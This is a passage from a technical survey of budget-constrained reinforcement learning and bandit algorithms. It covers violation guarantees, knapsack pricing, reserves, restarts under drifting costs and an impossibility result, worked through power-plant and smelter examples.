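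An operator who can accept a lower reward could stay within budget without the extra episodes, by running the version that needs fewer with the factory's budget lowered by 1. After 144 million episodes, the final policy would be within the real budget, but it might earn up to 6.7 less than the best policy, out of a possible 100. With the extra episodes, it would earn at most 1 less.

### What "zero" refers to

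"Zero violation" has a different meaning in almost every one of these theorems.

| Algorithm | What the operator must supply | What stays within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | a safe policy and a limit on its cost | expected cost in every episode |
| Zuo and Stradi | a safe policy and a limit on its cost | expected cost in every episode, counting the coin toss |
| Triple-Q | a sufficiently long run | total expected cost over the whole run |
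| Liu, Li and Yang | the Slater margin | expected cost of a policy drawn at random from all those used in training |
| Bai and colleagues | the Slater margin and a simulator | expected cost of the final policy, averaged over repeated training runs |

Only the guarantees in the first two rows protect individual episodes during learning. Liu, Li and Yang's theorem allows some training episodes to be well over budget if others are under it. Bai and colleagues' theorem even allows a training run to produce a policy that is over budget, provided that other runs offset the excess.

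None of the five guarantees that spending stays within a hard budget, because all of them concern expected cost. A slightly larger κ would cover random variation in the total cost over a long run, but not in the cost of a single episode.

Steps that use little of the resource can also offset steps that use a lot in the same episode. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* by limiting the average resource use of every action the agent takes. They do not assume a known safe policy, and their worst-case bound on total violation again grows like √K. If every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the total grows only like a power of log K.

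## Budgets that stop the process when they run out

The guarantees so far concern expected cost, so an agent can still exceed its budget in a particular run. A more direct way to enforce a limit is to stop the agent when the budget runs out. An agent that manages its budget badly then loses reward instead of overspending.

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced the standard model of a process that stops when its budget runs out. A bandit is a decision problem in which the state never changes. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of m actions, called arms, and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. In the knapsack version, each pick also uses up a random amount of one or more resources, at most one unit of each. The agent doesn't know the arms' average rewards and consumption, but these averages stay the same. Play ends when any resource runs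 out. A shop testing prices on a limited stock and an advertiser with a fixed sum to spend both face this problem.

Under the original definition, play stops in the round that takes consumption over the budget, and the reward from that round does not count. Consumption can therefore exceed the budget by up to one unit. To prevent this, an algorithm has to check the budget before it acts. The algorithm in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) stops when less than one unit of some resource remains, which adds only about the value of one unit to its regret bound.

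In the CMDP theorems, the process continues after the budget runs out. Suppose the power plant has 1,000 rounds and may emit 300 tonnes in total. If it burns dirty fuel every round, it earns 1,000 in a CMDP and overspends by 700 tonnes. With a hard stop, it earns 300 and then shuts down.

### The best mix of arms

With only dirty and clean fuel, it doesn't matter when the plant uses its allowance, because 300 rounds of dirty fuel earn 300 whether they come early or late. Pacing starts to matter if the plant can also burn gas, which earns 0.6 and emits 0.2 tonnes per round.

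If the plant burns only gas, it earns 600 and leaves 100 tonnes unused. If it burns dirty fuel for the first 200 rounds and then switches to gas, the remaining 100 tonnes last for only 500 more rounds, and it earns 500. To find the best combination, let x be the number of rounds with dirty fuel and y the number with gas:

maximise x + 0.6y subject to x + 0.2y ≤ 300 and x + y ≤ 1,000

The solution to this linear program is 125 rounds of dirty fuel and 875 of gas. This uses up both the emissions budget and the rounds, and earns 650.

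Badanidiyuru and colleagues use the value of this kind of program as their benchmark. The program treats random rewards and consumption as if they always equalled their averages. They prove that no policy can earn more than this value in expectation, even one that knows all the averages and watches the remaining budget. The benchmark allows mixtures of arms because a single arm can earn far less. For example, if each of ten arms uses up a different resource, an agent that rotates among them can earn ten times as much as one that sticks to a single arm.

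The dual of the linear program assigns a value to each tonne and each round. For the plant, both values are 0.5. A round of dirty fuel uses one tonne and one round, which are together worth 1, the same as its reward. A round of gas uses 0.2 tonnes and one round, which are together worth 0.6, also the same as its reward. A round of clean fuel uses a round worth 0.5 and earns nothing, so the plant should never use it. At these values, the allowance of 300 tonnes and 1,000 rounds is worth 650, the same as the best mix earns.

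### Prices that rise exponentially

PrimalDualBwK, one of two algorithms in the paper, learns these prices during play. It treats time as one of d resources and rescales consumption so that every budget equals the smallest one, B. For the plant, B is 300, and each round uses 0.3 units of time. The algorithm tries every arm once and then repeats three steps until a budget runs out:

1. Make an optimistic estimate of each arm's reward and consumption, high for reward and low for consumption.
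2. Choose the arm with the highest estimated reward per unit of priced consumption, its "bang per buck".
3. Multiply the price of each resource by (1 + ε)^c, where c is the estimated amount that the arm consumed and ε = √(ln d / B).

The prices never fall, but only their ratio affects the choice of arm. Apart from the trial rounds at the start, the price of emissions divided by the price of time is

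(1 + ε)^(emissions so far − 0.3 × rounds so far)

The exponent is the plant's overspend compared with an even pace of 0.3 tonnes per round, so the relative price grows exponentially with past overspending. Under the ordinary additive update, the price is proportional to past overspending, except where the price hits zero.

Suppose the plant knows every figure exactly. Both prices start at 1, which makes emissions too expensive relative to time, so after the three trial rounds the plant burns gas for 257 rounds. Each of these rounds uses 0.1 tonnes less than the even pace, and the relative price of emissions slowly falls until dirty fuel becomes the better choice. One round of dirty fuel raises the relative price enough to make gas the better choice for the next seven. This eight-round cycle repeats to the end, so the plant burns dirty fuel in one round out of eight, which is exactly the best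 share. The plant earns 637 in total, 2 per cent less than the best mix, because it never uses the 25 tonnes it saved at the start.

The proof for known figures starts from the best mix, which uses at most B of each resource and earns OPT, the value of the linear program. If the prices are scaled to add up to 1, the mix's priced consumption is at most B, so at least one arm earns OPT/B or more per unit of priced consumption. The algorithm always picks the arm with the highest such ratio, so its reward is at least OPT/B times its total priced consumption.

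That total is nearly B. When play stops, consumption of some resource has reached B. Multiplicative updates shift weight towards the most heavily used resource, and a standard result shows that the priced total falls short of that resource's consumption by at most about 2√(B ln d). The algorithm therefore loses a share of about 2√(ln d / B) of the best reward, plus a little for the trial rounds. For the plant, the guaranteed reward is at least 579.

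An advertiser who expects more customers in December might want to save money for them rather than spend at an even pace. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that existing primal-dual methods can also use the price to penalise departures from a spending plan that varies over time.

### Why small budgets are hard

When the agent has to learn the averages, its regret is at most of order

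√(m·OPT) + OPT·√(m/B)

up to logarithmic factors. Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from those factors.

The second term is the best reward multiplied by √(m/B). With three arms, this is 0.17 per cent of the best reward for a budget of a million units, 1.7 per cent for 10,000 units and 17 per cent for 100 units. The percentage doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so adding rounds without increasing the budget doesn't reduce the percentage lost.

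Suppose three arms use the resource so rarely that a budget of 100 units lasts for a million rounds, and the best policy earns 500,000. The second term is then about 87,000. Without a resource limit, the bound would be at most about 1,700. The limit makes the bound larger because the agent must learn which arms use the least of the resource, mainly from the few rounds in which they use any. In the example behind the lower bound, all arms earn the same and one consumes slightly less than the others, but an agent with a small budget runs out before it can tell which one.

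Regret bounds that depend only on the number of rounds, T, can be useless when the budget is small. A shop with 500 items to sell at a price of at most 1 each can't lose more than 500 in revenue, but if a million customers visit, a bound of √T is 1,000. For this pricing problem, Badanidiyuru and colleagues obtain a bound of order B^(2/3), where B is the number of items. For 500 items, that is about 63, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

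Small budgets still cause difficulty in recent work. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) studies how far rewards fall below a target, and one of its main error bounds contains the factor T/B, which grows as the budget B shrinks. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) allows a budget of any size, but it bounds overspending instead of stopping the agent.

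### Holding back a reserve

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects which states come next, so the agent has to budget for whole sequences of actions. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) gave the first regret guarantee for a hard budget B shared by K episodes. The guarantee assumes that the agent can skip an episode, earning no reward and consuming no resources.

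The algorithm plans each episode as if the total budget were (1 − ε)B. It estimates rewards and consumption optimistically, then solves a linear program for the best policy with an expected consumption of at most (1 − ε)B/K. The remaining εB is a reserve, as in budget tightening, but here it also has to cover random variation in the agent's actual consumption.

Let G be the bound on total overspending for the same algorithm without a reserve. Brantley and colleagues set ε = G/B, which makes the reserve equal to G. With high probability, total consumption then stays within B. The reserve reduces reward by at most εH per episode, by the same argument as for a tightened budget, with sitting out as the policy that consumes least. Learning errors reduce reward by at most the same amount, so the average regret per episode is at most 2HG/B.

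G grows like √K, so the total budget has to grow faster than √K for the average regret to vanish. An earlier method for a single long episode needed a budget of order K^(2/3). For the simulated factory with episodes of 100 steps, however, G is about 5 million × √K, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the budget is about 17K. The reserve would exceed the entire budget until about 90 billion episodes.

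If the operator knows the plant's figures, the plant needs a much smaller reserve. Suppose the operator picks the fuel at random in every round, with a 12.5 per cent chance of dirty fuel. The plant then uses 300 tonnes on average, so it runs out early in about half of all runs. Lowering the chance to 10 per cent reduces average use to 280 tonnes. The plant then runs out early in fewer than one run in a hundred, and its average reward is 640.

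The reserve does not raise the average reward in this case. Without it, the plant earns about 643 on average, because it usually runs out of budget only shortly before the end. A reserve this large therefore makes sense only if stopping does harm beyond the lost reward. Brantley and colleagues think it acceptable for a car to run out of fuel if this happens rarely. For a power plant that supplies a hospital, an early stop could be worse than a few extra tonnes of emissions.

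### Making the remaining budget part of the state

The plant can avoid this trade-off by checking its meter. It can burn more dirty fuel if it has used less than expected, and switch to gas if it has used more. It could then use exactly 300 tonnes and earn 650. To learn this behaviour, an agent needs the remaining budget as part of its state.

*Episodic Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks under Conversion Models* (Cheung and Li, 2025) applies this approach to repeated episodes that each have their own hard budget, such as an advertiser's daily allowance. The algorithm estimates U(b), the best reward obtainable in the rest of the episode with b units left, by working backwards from the end of the episode and excluding every action that might use more than b units. An action that uses d units reduces the later reward by U(b) − U(b − d), so this difference acts as a price. The price depends on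 how much budget and time remain, unlike a single learned multiplier.

Regret is of order H√T plus a term for estimating how customers respond, where T is now the number of episodes and H is the number of decisions in each. The starting budgets can be any size. Cheung and Li also explain why the linear-programming benchmark is unsuitable for repeated episodes. In some problems, it exceeds what any policy can earn in one episode by order √H, and the gap remains when the episode is repeated.

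The method is practical only when there is one resource. If each decision uses at most one unit and an episode has 100 decisions, the algorithm needs about 10,000 values of U. With three resources, it would need 100 million.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the same idea to robots controlled by neural networks. They add to the state a number z, the share of the budget that remains. The agent gets its normal reward while z is at least zero, and a large fixed penalty replaces that reward at every step once z is negative. Any standard learning algorithm can then train on the altered task without a multiplier.

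If the penalty is infinite and some policy has a finite expected loss, the best policy's actual consumption stays within the budget with probability one. In practice the penalty has to be finite, and the theorem guarantees only that the best achievable value approaches the ideal one as the penalty grows. In one task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but penalties of 10,000 or more increased it again, probably for numerical reasons.

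Sootla and colleagues tested trained policies with five random seeds and 100 runs per seed. On a pendulum swing-up task, all 500 runs of their method stayed within the budget, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it in some runs. This result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent. In Safety Gym, a few runs of their method did exceed the budget.

On a double pendulum, an agent trained with the penalty but not shown its remaining budget became too cautious, leaving much of the budget unused and performing far worse. Knowing the remaining budget also lets one policy work under several limits. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within limits of 40 and 80 at least as well as policies trained on a single budget of 60.

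The main drawback is slower learning. If the factory recorded its remaining budget in 100 levels, it would have 1,800 states instead of 18. The estimation term in Efroni and colleagues' bound implies that it would then need 100 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. An algorithm that knows how much each action consumes can avoid some of this slowdown, because it can calculate the next budget level instead of learning it. Sootla and colleagues also note that their method does not prevent overspending during training.

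*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) takes the remaining budget into account when learning from recorded data. It works out which combinations of state and budget are still safe, so that an agent can avoid states it could not escape with its remaining budget.

### Combining a price, a reserve and a stop

The table compares several ways to run the plant with 1,000 rounds and 300 tonnes, assuming every figure is known. All of them include a hard stop.

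| Method | Average reward | Runs that stop early |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty fuel in every round | 300 | all |
| Random choice with the best average mix | 643 | about half |
| Random choice with a reserve of 20 tonnes | 640 | fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Prices that rise with consumption | 637 | none |
| Mix adjusted to the remaining budget | 650 | none |

Only the hard stop enforces the limit when the estimates are wrong, and all it needs is an accurate meter. However, it doesn't guide how the budget is spent. A price does this with little computation, and a reserve makes the stop less likely to be needed. Brantley and colleagues show that these parts can work together. In their experiments, which limited expected consumption, they replaced the linear program with a learned price. An operator could do the same while keeping a reserve and a hard stop.

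Designers decide separately whether to use the stop during training. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to complete tasks in simulated apps and a grid world. The budgets limited the number of turns, tokens or calls to other software, and the models were shown their remaining budget at every turn. Lamb and colleagues then measured how often each model finished a task within its budget, the relevant measure if an operator cuts it off at the limit. The table shows how far some of the training methods fell short of the best method at each budget, on average over eight experiments.

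| Treatment of overspending in training | Average gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stop the model at the limit | 7.56 |
| Charge a learned price for going over | 7.46 |
| Give a reward of −1 | 6.00 |
| Give no reward | 3.33 |
| Charge a learned price plus a penalty for the size of the overspend | 2.92 |

Letting a model go over budget and then withholding the reward worked better than stopping it. When training stops at the limit, the model never learns from the actions it would have taken afterwards. The small difference between the last two methods may be chance, since each experiment used only one random seed, shared by all methods.

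Each budget size has its own learned price. With a single shared price, a model could overspend on tight budgets and offset this by underspending on generous ones. Training on budgets also led the models to make more software calls per turn when they had fewer turns, about 1.9 with ten turns compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32.

The reward of −1 generally produced the fewest overruns, but it also made models less likely to finish tasks, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit. No method kept every model within budget in all settings, so an operator with a strict limit would still need to stop the model at that limit.

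## Environments that drift: periodic restarts

Almost all the guarantees so far assume that the average cost of each action stays the same across episodes, but in many energy systems it changes. California's carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of electricity, varies by about 100 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour within a day, according to *Flex* (2025), a paper on scheduling computing work. When costs change, the right price usually changes too, and a primal-dual method finds the new price only by overspending or underspending for a while.

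### What a late price costs

Under the ledger rule, the price rises by η for each unit of overspend, as long as the price stays above zero and below any ceiling. If a lasting change raises the right price by Δ, the agent overspends by a total of Δ/η before the price reaches its new level. With η = 1/√K, this total is Δ√K.

Suppose a smelter runs on grid electricity, and each episode lasts an hour. When it runs at a share x of its capacity, it earns 2x − x², because it fills the most profitable orders first. It emits x tonnes per hour when the grid is clean and 2x when the grid is dirty, and its cap is 0.8 tonnes per hour. The smelter knows these figures and always picks the output that maximizes its earnings minus λ times its emissions, where λ is the current price on emissions. It then emits 1 − λ/2 tonnes in a clean hour and 2 − 2λ in a dirty one, so the price that brings emissions to the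 cap is 0.4 on a clean grid and 0.6 on a dirty one.

With η = 0.01, the price has settled at 0.4 when the grid turns dirty. In the first dirty hour the smelter emits 1.2 tonnes, 50 per cent more than its cap. The price takes about 150 hours to rise 95 per cent of the way to 0.6, and the total overspend is 0.2/0.01 = 20 tonnes. When the grid turns clean again, the price is at first too high, and the smelter emits 20 tonnes less than its cap allows before the price settles. The table shows the results over 10,000 hours if the grid keeps alternating.

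| | Grid changes every 1,000 hours | Grid changes every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Price | moves between 0.4 and 0.6 | stays close to 0.56 |
| Highest weak violation | 20 tonnes | about 1 tonne |
| Strong violation | 100 tonnes | 400 tonnes |

With changes every 12 hours, the price is too slow to follow the grid at all. The smelter exceeds its cap by 0.08 tonnes in every dirty hour and stays below it by the same amount in every clean hour. The clean hours offset the excesses in the weak violation but not in the strong violation, where the excesses add up.

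This is a failure if the cap is an hourly limit, but the slow price is an advantage if only the annual total matters. At the steady price, the smelter earns 1.608 over a clean hour and a dirty hour together, compared with 1.600 if it meets the cap exactly in each, because it emits more in the hours when cutting output would cost more.

The gain can be much larger in practice. Lierse, Moghaddam and Werner (2026), in *Using Budgets to Reduce Application Emissions*, simulated a computer application on real hourly carbon intensities from three countries. In Germany, where the intensity varies widely, a cumulative budget let the application complete up to 36 per cent more of its tasks than a fixed limit on its emission rate. On the steadier French and Polish grids, the budget and the fixed limit did equally well.

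### Choosing the step size

A larger η shortens the lag but makes the price respond more to random noise. Suppose the smelter's meter readings vary randomly around the expected emissions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 tonnes. When the grid changes every 1,000 hours, the lag causes 100 tonnes of strong violation at η = 0.01, and random price movements cause about 90 more. At η = 0.1, the lag causes 10 tonnes, but random price movements cause about 300.

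The proportional term from PID control spreads the overspend caused by the lag over more hours and lowers its peak, but the total is still Δ divided by the integral gain.

An operator can do better by using what is known about how the environment changes. The SA-PD algorithm from *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matches the step size to the measured rate of drift, looks for sudden jumps and learns repeating cycles. Compared with methods that ignore such patterns, it reduced strong violation by up to 53 per cent on real data sets, including one on electricity scheduling.

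If the constraint moves by at most δ per round, their bound on strong violation over T rounds is of order √(Tδ) + Tδ. The second term grows in proportion to T unless the drift slows. Their method also requires the agent to see the whole constraint after each round, including how much of the resource other decisions would have used. The smelter could calculate this from the published carbon intensity, but an agent that has to learn its resource use by trial and error could not.

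### Old data and wrong estimates

An agent that learns its resource use from past data can also underestimate it when the environment changes, and updating the price faster does not fix this. Suppose the smelter estimates its emissions per unit of output by averaging all its past readings. After 1,000 clean hours and 1,000 dirty ones, its estimate is 1.5 tonnes, although the true figure is now 2. It chooses an output level at which it expects to emit 0.8 tonnes, but it emits 1.07. If the price update uses the estimate, the ledger shows no overspend, so the price doesn't rise.

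The optimistic bonuses from the earlier algorithms do not help, because they shrink as data accumulate. After 2,000 hours, the agent treats its wrong estimate as precise.

The simplest remedy is to discard old data at regular intervals. Suppose the agent starts afresh every W episodes. Its random errors then add up to about √W in each block, or K/√W over the K/W blocks. The environment also changes within each block. If the total change over the run is B, the average change within a block is BW/K, and an error of that size in each of K episodes adds up to BW. Longer blocks reduce the first error and increase the second. The two are equal at

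W = (K/B)^(2/3)

where each is K^(2/3) B^(1/3). Learning in a changing environment therefore has a worse rate than √K even when the agent picks the best possible block length.

### Restarts with a price

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, gave the first such guarantees for CMDPs in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities all change. They measure performance by dynamic regret, which is the total reward the agent loses over all episodes compared with using, in each episode, the best policy that meets that episode's budget.

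No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low if the best policy changes completely in every episode, so the bounds depend on variation budgets. One budget adds up the changes in rewards, costs and transition probabilities from each episode to the next. Another adds up the changes in the best policy. Neither limits the other, since a tiny change in costs can make a different action best. Below, B stands for the sum of the two. (*Variation* budgets limit how much the environment changes and have nothing to do with the resource budget.)

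The PROPD-PPO algorithm has the usual policy and price updates plus two kinds of restart. Every W episodes it discards the data behind its estimates, and every L episodes it resets the policy so that all actions are equally likely. Resetting the policy matters because the policy update multiplies probabilities. An action that was poor for a long time may have a probability of one in a billion, and the agent would need many updates to start using it again. The price carries over across restarts.

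The price update depends on what the operator knows about the constraint. Ding and Lavaei offer two alternatives:

- The operator knows a Slater margin ρ that some policy achieves in every episode. The algorithm then uses the ordinary update with the usual ceiling of 2H/ρ.
- The operator knows how much the costs and transition probabilities change within each block. No margin is necessary, as long as some policy meets the budget in every episode. Since the right price may then have no upper limit, the algorithm removes the ceiling and lets the price lose a small fraction of its value in each episode. It also makes its estimates more optimistic, by an amount that covers the known change.

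The table gives their bounds for K episodes (they write M), leaving out logarithms and factors for problem size. The linear models are the kind OPDOP uses for large state spaces.

| Problem | Known about the constraint | Dynamic regret | Weak violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few states | margin ρ | K^(2/3) B^(1/3) / ρ | K^(2/3) B^(1/3) / ρ |
| Few states | change within each block | K^(2/3) B^(1/3) to K^(3/4) B^(1/3) | K^(5/6) B^(1/3) to K^(3/4) B^(1/3) |
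| Linear model | margin ρ | K^(3/4) B^(1/3) / ρ | K^(3/4) B^(1/3) / ρ |
| Linear model | change within each block | K^(3/4) B^(1/3) | K^(3/4) B^(1/3) |

In the second row, the operator can choose a point in the range, but a lower regret bound means a higher violation bound. Ding and Lavaei argue that weak violation is acceptable for energy systems and supply chains because supply and demand only have to balance in the long run.

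### When the bounds promise nothing

A bound that grows in proportion to K allows the same average overspend forever. With few states and a known margin, this happens when B is of order K, so the environment changes by a constant amount per episode. For linear models, it happens at a much smaller total variation, B = K^(3/4), which is 1,000 instead of 10,000 in a run of 10,000 episodes. In the second row of the table, the violation bound can become linear at a variation of only √K, or 100, if the operator chooses the lowest regret bound.

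A grid with a daily cycle reaches this point. If the smelter's emissions are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, each change of the grid shifts the emissions at full capacity by 0.5. Two changes a day add up to a variation of 365 over the 8,760 hours of a year. Even if B includes nothing else and the factors missing from the table are all 1, K^(2/3) B^(1/3) corresponds to an average overspend of about 0.7 tonnes per hour, nearly as much as the cap. Running for more years does not lower this average, because B grows as fast as K.

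The operator can avoid most of this by choosing a longer episode. Ding and Lavaei's variation budgets compare each step of an episode with the same step of the next, so changes within an episode do not count. If an episode lasts a day instead of an hour, a cycle that repeats exactly every day has zero variation. Only the differences between days remain, such as those caused by the weather. However, the resource budget then applies to the whole day, and the bounds in most cases contain a factor of H^(5/2), where H is now 24.

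### Zero violation, and an unknown rate of change

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, combined restarts with a tightened budget. They adapted Triple-Q, which updates its dual variable only once per block of episodes, so that it also resets its Q-values and visit counts at the end of each block. The new version tightens the budget by an amount proportional to B^(1/3) / K^(1/5), enough to cancel the overspending due to drift. Weak violation at the end of the run is then zero in expectation, and dynamic regret is of order K^(4/5) B^(1/3).

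The rate K^(4/5) is the same as for Triple-Q in a fixed environment, because Triple-Q already worked in blocks. The minimum run length is also as extreme as before if the total variation is 1, and it becomes 32 times as long if the variation is eight times as large.

The theorem also assumes that no block contains more than an average share of the total change. A single large jump breaks this assumption unless the operator sets B high enough to allow for such a jump in every block.

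Both algorithms need B in advance. Wei and colleagues remove this requirement by treating the choice of B as a bandit problem. They divide the run into epochs and restart the algorithm in each one with one of several guesses for B. A second learning algorithm chooses each guess based on how earlier guesses performed. It counts an epoch's reward only if the epoch met the constraint, and adds a small bonus for the constrained quantity so that a small violation scores better than a large one.

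When B is unknown, violation is still zero, but regret rises to order K^(8/9). Halving the average regret then takes 512 times as many episodes, compared with 32 times when B is known. The power plant's minimum run length becomes roughly 10⁷⁹ episodes.

In a small simulated grid world, the version with known B learned to perform well and met the constraint while the environment changed. The original Triple-Q and a restarting algorithm without constraints both violated the constraint. This experiment is better evidence than the theorem that the method can work in runs of practical length, but only for problems of that size.

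### Bandits with changing constraints

The separate effects of drift on regret and violation are easier to see in bandit problems, which have no changing states. Si Salem (2026), in *Bandits in Flux*, proved that if one fixed mix of actions stays at least ρ below the limit in every round, weak violation over T rounds can stay of order √T however much the costs and constraints drift. The margin keeps the price below a constant, and the ledger rule then gives the square-root bound. This matches the smelter, whose weak violation never exceeded 20 tonnes however often the grid changed.

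The drift appears in the dynamic regret instead, which is of order

min( √(PT), V^(1/3) T^(2/3) )

Here P is the total change in the best mix of actions, and V is the total change in rewards. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even without a constraint.

The algorithm keeps the probability of every action above a small minimum instead of restarting, so any action can recover quickly when conditions change. Si Salem argues that methods that discard old data depend on a schedule fixed in advance and can do badly when changes are irregular. In a simulation with 25 actions whose costs and constraints shifted six times, the new algorithm had lower costs and less violation than a method with restarts, with both methods tuned.

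If P and V are unknown, running several copies of the algorithm with different settings keeps the √T bound on violation but raises the two terms of the regret bound to √P T^(2/3) and V^(1/3) T^(7/9). The constants are large. With three actions and a margin of 0.3, the violation bound exceeds 200,000 × √T even when P and V are known, so it improves on the trivial limit only after about 46 billion rounds.

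Limiting strong violation requires a different measure of change. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) uses C, the sum over all rounds of the distance between the current average costs and the fixed costs that best fit the whole run. The paper's bound on strong violation is of order √T + C, and the operator does not need to know C. Regret is also of order √T + C if the agent sees the costs of all actions after each round, but it rises to √T + C√T if the agent sees only the cost of the action it took. An earlier paper, *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024), gives bounds of order √T + C for both regret and strong violation in CMDPs, but its C also includes changes in rewards.

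C and the variation budget suit different kinds of change. If the smelter's grid turns dirty once, halfway through 10,000 hours, and stays dirty, the variation in its emissions at full capacity is 0.5, but C is at least 2,500. If the grid is clean except for 50 separate dirty hours, the variation is 50, but these emissions add 25 to C. A bound in terms of C is therefore useful for occasional faults but weak for a lasting shift. When C grows in proportion to T, these bounds also grow linearly, which is unavoidable because no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear under arbitrary change.

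### What an operator would have to know

To run PROPD-PPO, an operator needs to know the length of the run, an upper limit on B, and either the Slater margin or the change within each block. The operator of an energy system can calculate past changes in carbon intensity from hourly records. But B also includes changes in the best policy, which the operator cannot calculate without solving the problem for each episode. Past records are also limited as a guide, because one calm year is weak evidence that the next will be calm.

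The assumption of a known margin is least plausible when the margin matters most. Lierse and colleagues point out that in a long spell of high carbon intensity, an idle server's power draw may use up its whole allowance. No policy then stays below the limit, so the margin is zero. Si Salem's requirement that some fixed mix of actions meet the limit in every round also fails.

The alternative assumption fits energy systems better because, as Ding and Lavaei note, their operators usually have demand forecasts. For the smelter with changes every 1,000 hours, the formula for W gives blocks of about 160 hours, so the forecast would have to reach about a week ahead and give a reliable upper limit on the change in the block. An ordinary forecast gives the most likely change, and the guarantee fails if the real change is larger.

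Forecasts can also help in settings these theorems don't cover. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to merge into traffic whose density and aggressiveness kept changing. The program predicts the next change and compares its size with changes from which the agent recovered quickly in training. If the predicted change is larger, it tightens the safety limit in advance and replaces actions that look too risky. This reduced violations mainly just after a change, when a learned multiplier would still be adjusting. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) also reports fewer violations with limits that adapt to predicted conditions than with fixed ones.

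A smelter that can read the current carbon intensity doesn't have to learn it. It can multiply the published figure by its own power use, which changes far less, and include the intensity in its state. If it needs to meet an hourly cap, it can keep separate prices for clean and dirty hours, so that the lag occurs once per price instead of at every change. It then needs restarts only for changes it still can't predict, such as ageing equipment or new customers.

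Methods that manage long-term carbon budgets almost always treat carbon intensity as independent of the user's decisions, according to *A Novel Hierarchical Co-Optimization Framework for Coordinated Task Scheduling and Power Dispatch* (2025), a paper on networks of data centres. This assumption can fail for very large users. If many data centres move their work to the same clean hour, other power plants may have to start up, making that hour less clean than forecast.

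## Budgets under arbitrary change: an impossibility result and the guarantees that remain

The restart methods have useful bounds only if the environment changes slowly enough. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that if costs can change arbitrarily, no learner can always meet its average budget and also earn as much as the best fixed choice that would have met it. Researchers call arbitrary change "adversarial" because the proofs imagine an opponent who sets the conditions after watching the learner. A guarantee against such an opponent holds however conditions change, so it also covers real environments, which are rarely hostile.

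### A game the learner cannot win

The counterexample has no states. In each round, a machine must choose to work or rest before it knows whether conditions are easy or hard. Costs in the table are relative to the budget, and the average overspend must not exceed zero.

| | Easy round | Hard round |
|---|---|---|
| Work | earns 1, saves 1 | earns 1, overspends by 1 |
| Rest | earns 0, saves 1 | loses 1, saves 1 |

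Working always earns more than not working, so the machine should work as often as the budget allows. If at most half of the rounds are hard, it can work in every round and earn 1 per round, because the budget saved in easy rounds covers the hard ones. If every round is hard, it can work only half the time, and its average reward is 0. If the share q of hard rounds is between 1/2 and 1, the machine does best by working in a share 1/(2q) of the rounds, and its average reward is 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q.

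The learner does not know q in advance. The opponent exploits this by repeating two phases:

1. Every round is hard until the learner's share of work, counted from the start of the game, has fallen to three-quarters or less.
2. Every round is then easy, for as many rounds as phase 1 lasted.

If the learner keeps working more than three-quarters of the time, phase 1 never ends and the average overspend stays at half a unit or more. If the learner cuts back, phase 2 follows. When phase 2 ends, exactly half of all rounds so far have been hard, so a machine that always worked would have met the budget and earned 1 per round. But the learner rested in at least a quarter of the rounds up to the end of phase 1, and those rounds make up at least half of all rounds so far. It has therefore rested at least an eighth of the time, so its average reward is at most 7/8. The phases repeat forever, so this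 shortfall never disappears.

Knowing the length of the run does not help. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the first 500 are hard. If the other 500 turn out to be easy, each early rest lost 2 units, because the learner lost 1 instead of earning 1. If instead a coin toss decides each of the other 500 rounds, a learner that worked throughout the first half has to rest throughout the second to get back within budget, and it earns about 250. The best fixed mix works two-thirds of the time and earns about 417. The best compromise is to rest in about 56 of the first 500 rounds, which earns about 111 units less than the best fixed mix in either case.

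### What a learner can still guarantee

Mannor and colleagues also worked out the best possible guarantee for a single budget. It is the highest convex curve that never rises above the graph of the best average reward in hindsight for each value of q. In the game, this curve is the straight line 1 − q, so when half of the rounds are hard, the learner can count on an average reward of 0.5, compared with 1 in hindsight. No learner can guarantee more if its average spending has to stay within budget throughout an endless run. Whether the same holds for several budgets was an open question in 2009.

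One way to reach this guarantee is to forecast the next round's conditions and choose the best mix of actions that meets the budget under the forecast. The forecasts have to be calibrated, so that of the rounds given a 30 per cent chance of being hard, about 30 per cent are hard. Mannor and colleagues knew of no efficient way to make such forecasts, so they tested two simpler methods on a practical problem.

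A controller had to decide when to put a computer's processor to sleep. Every 16 milliseconds, it chose one of eleven settings, from sleeping at once to staying awake for the whole interval. The reward was the share of the interval the processor slept. If the processor was asleep when the user's activity required it, the user had to wait for it to wake, which counted as a cost of 1. The data came from a 90-minute recording of a benchmark that imitates an average Windows user.

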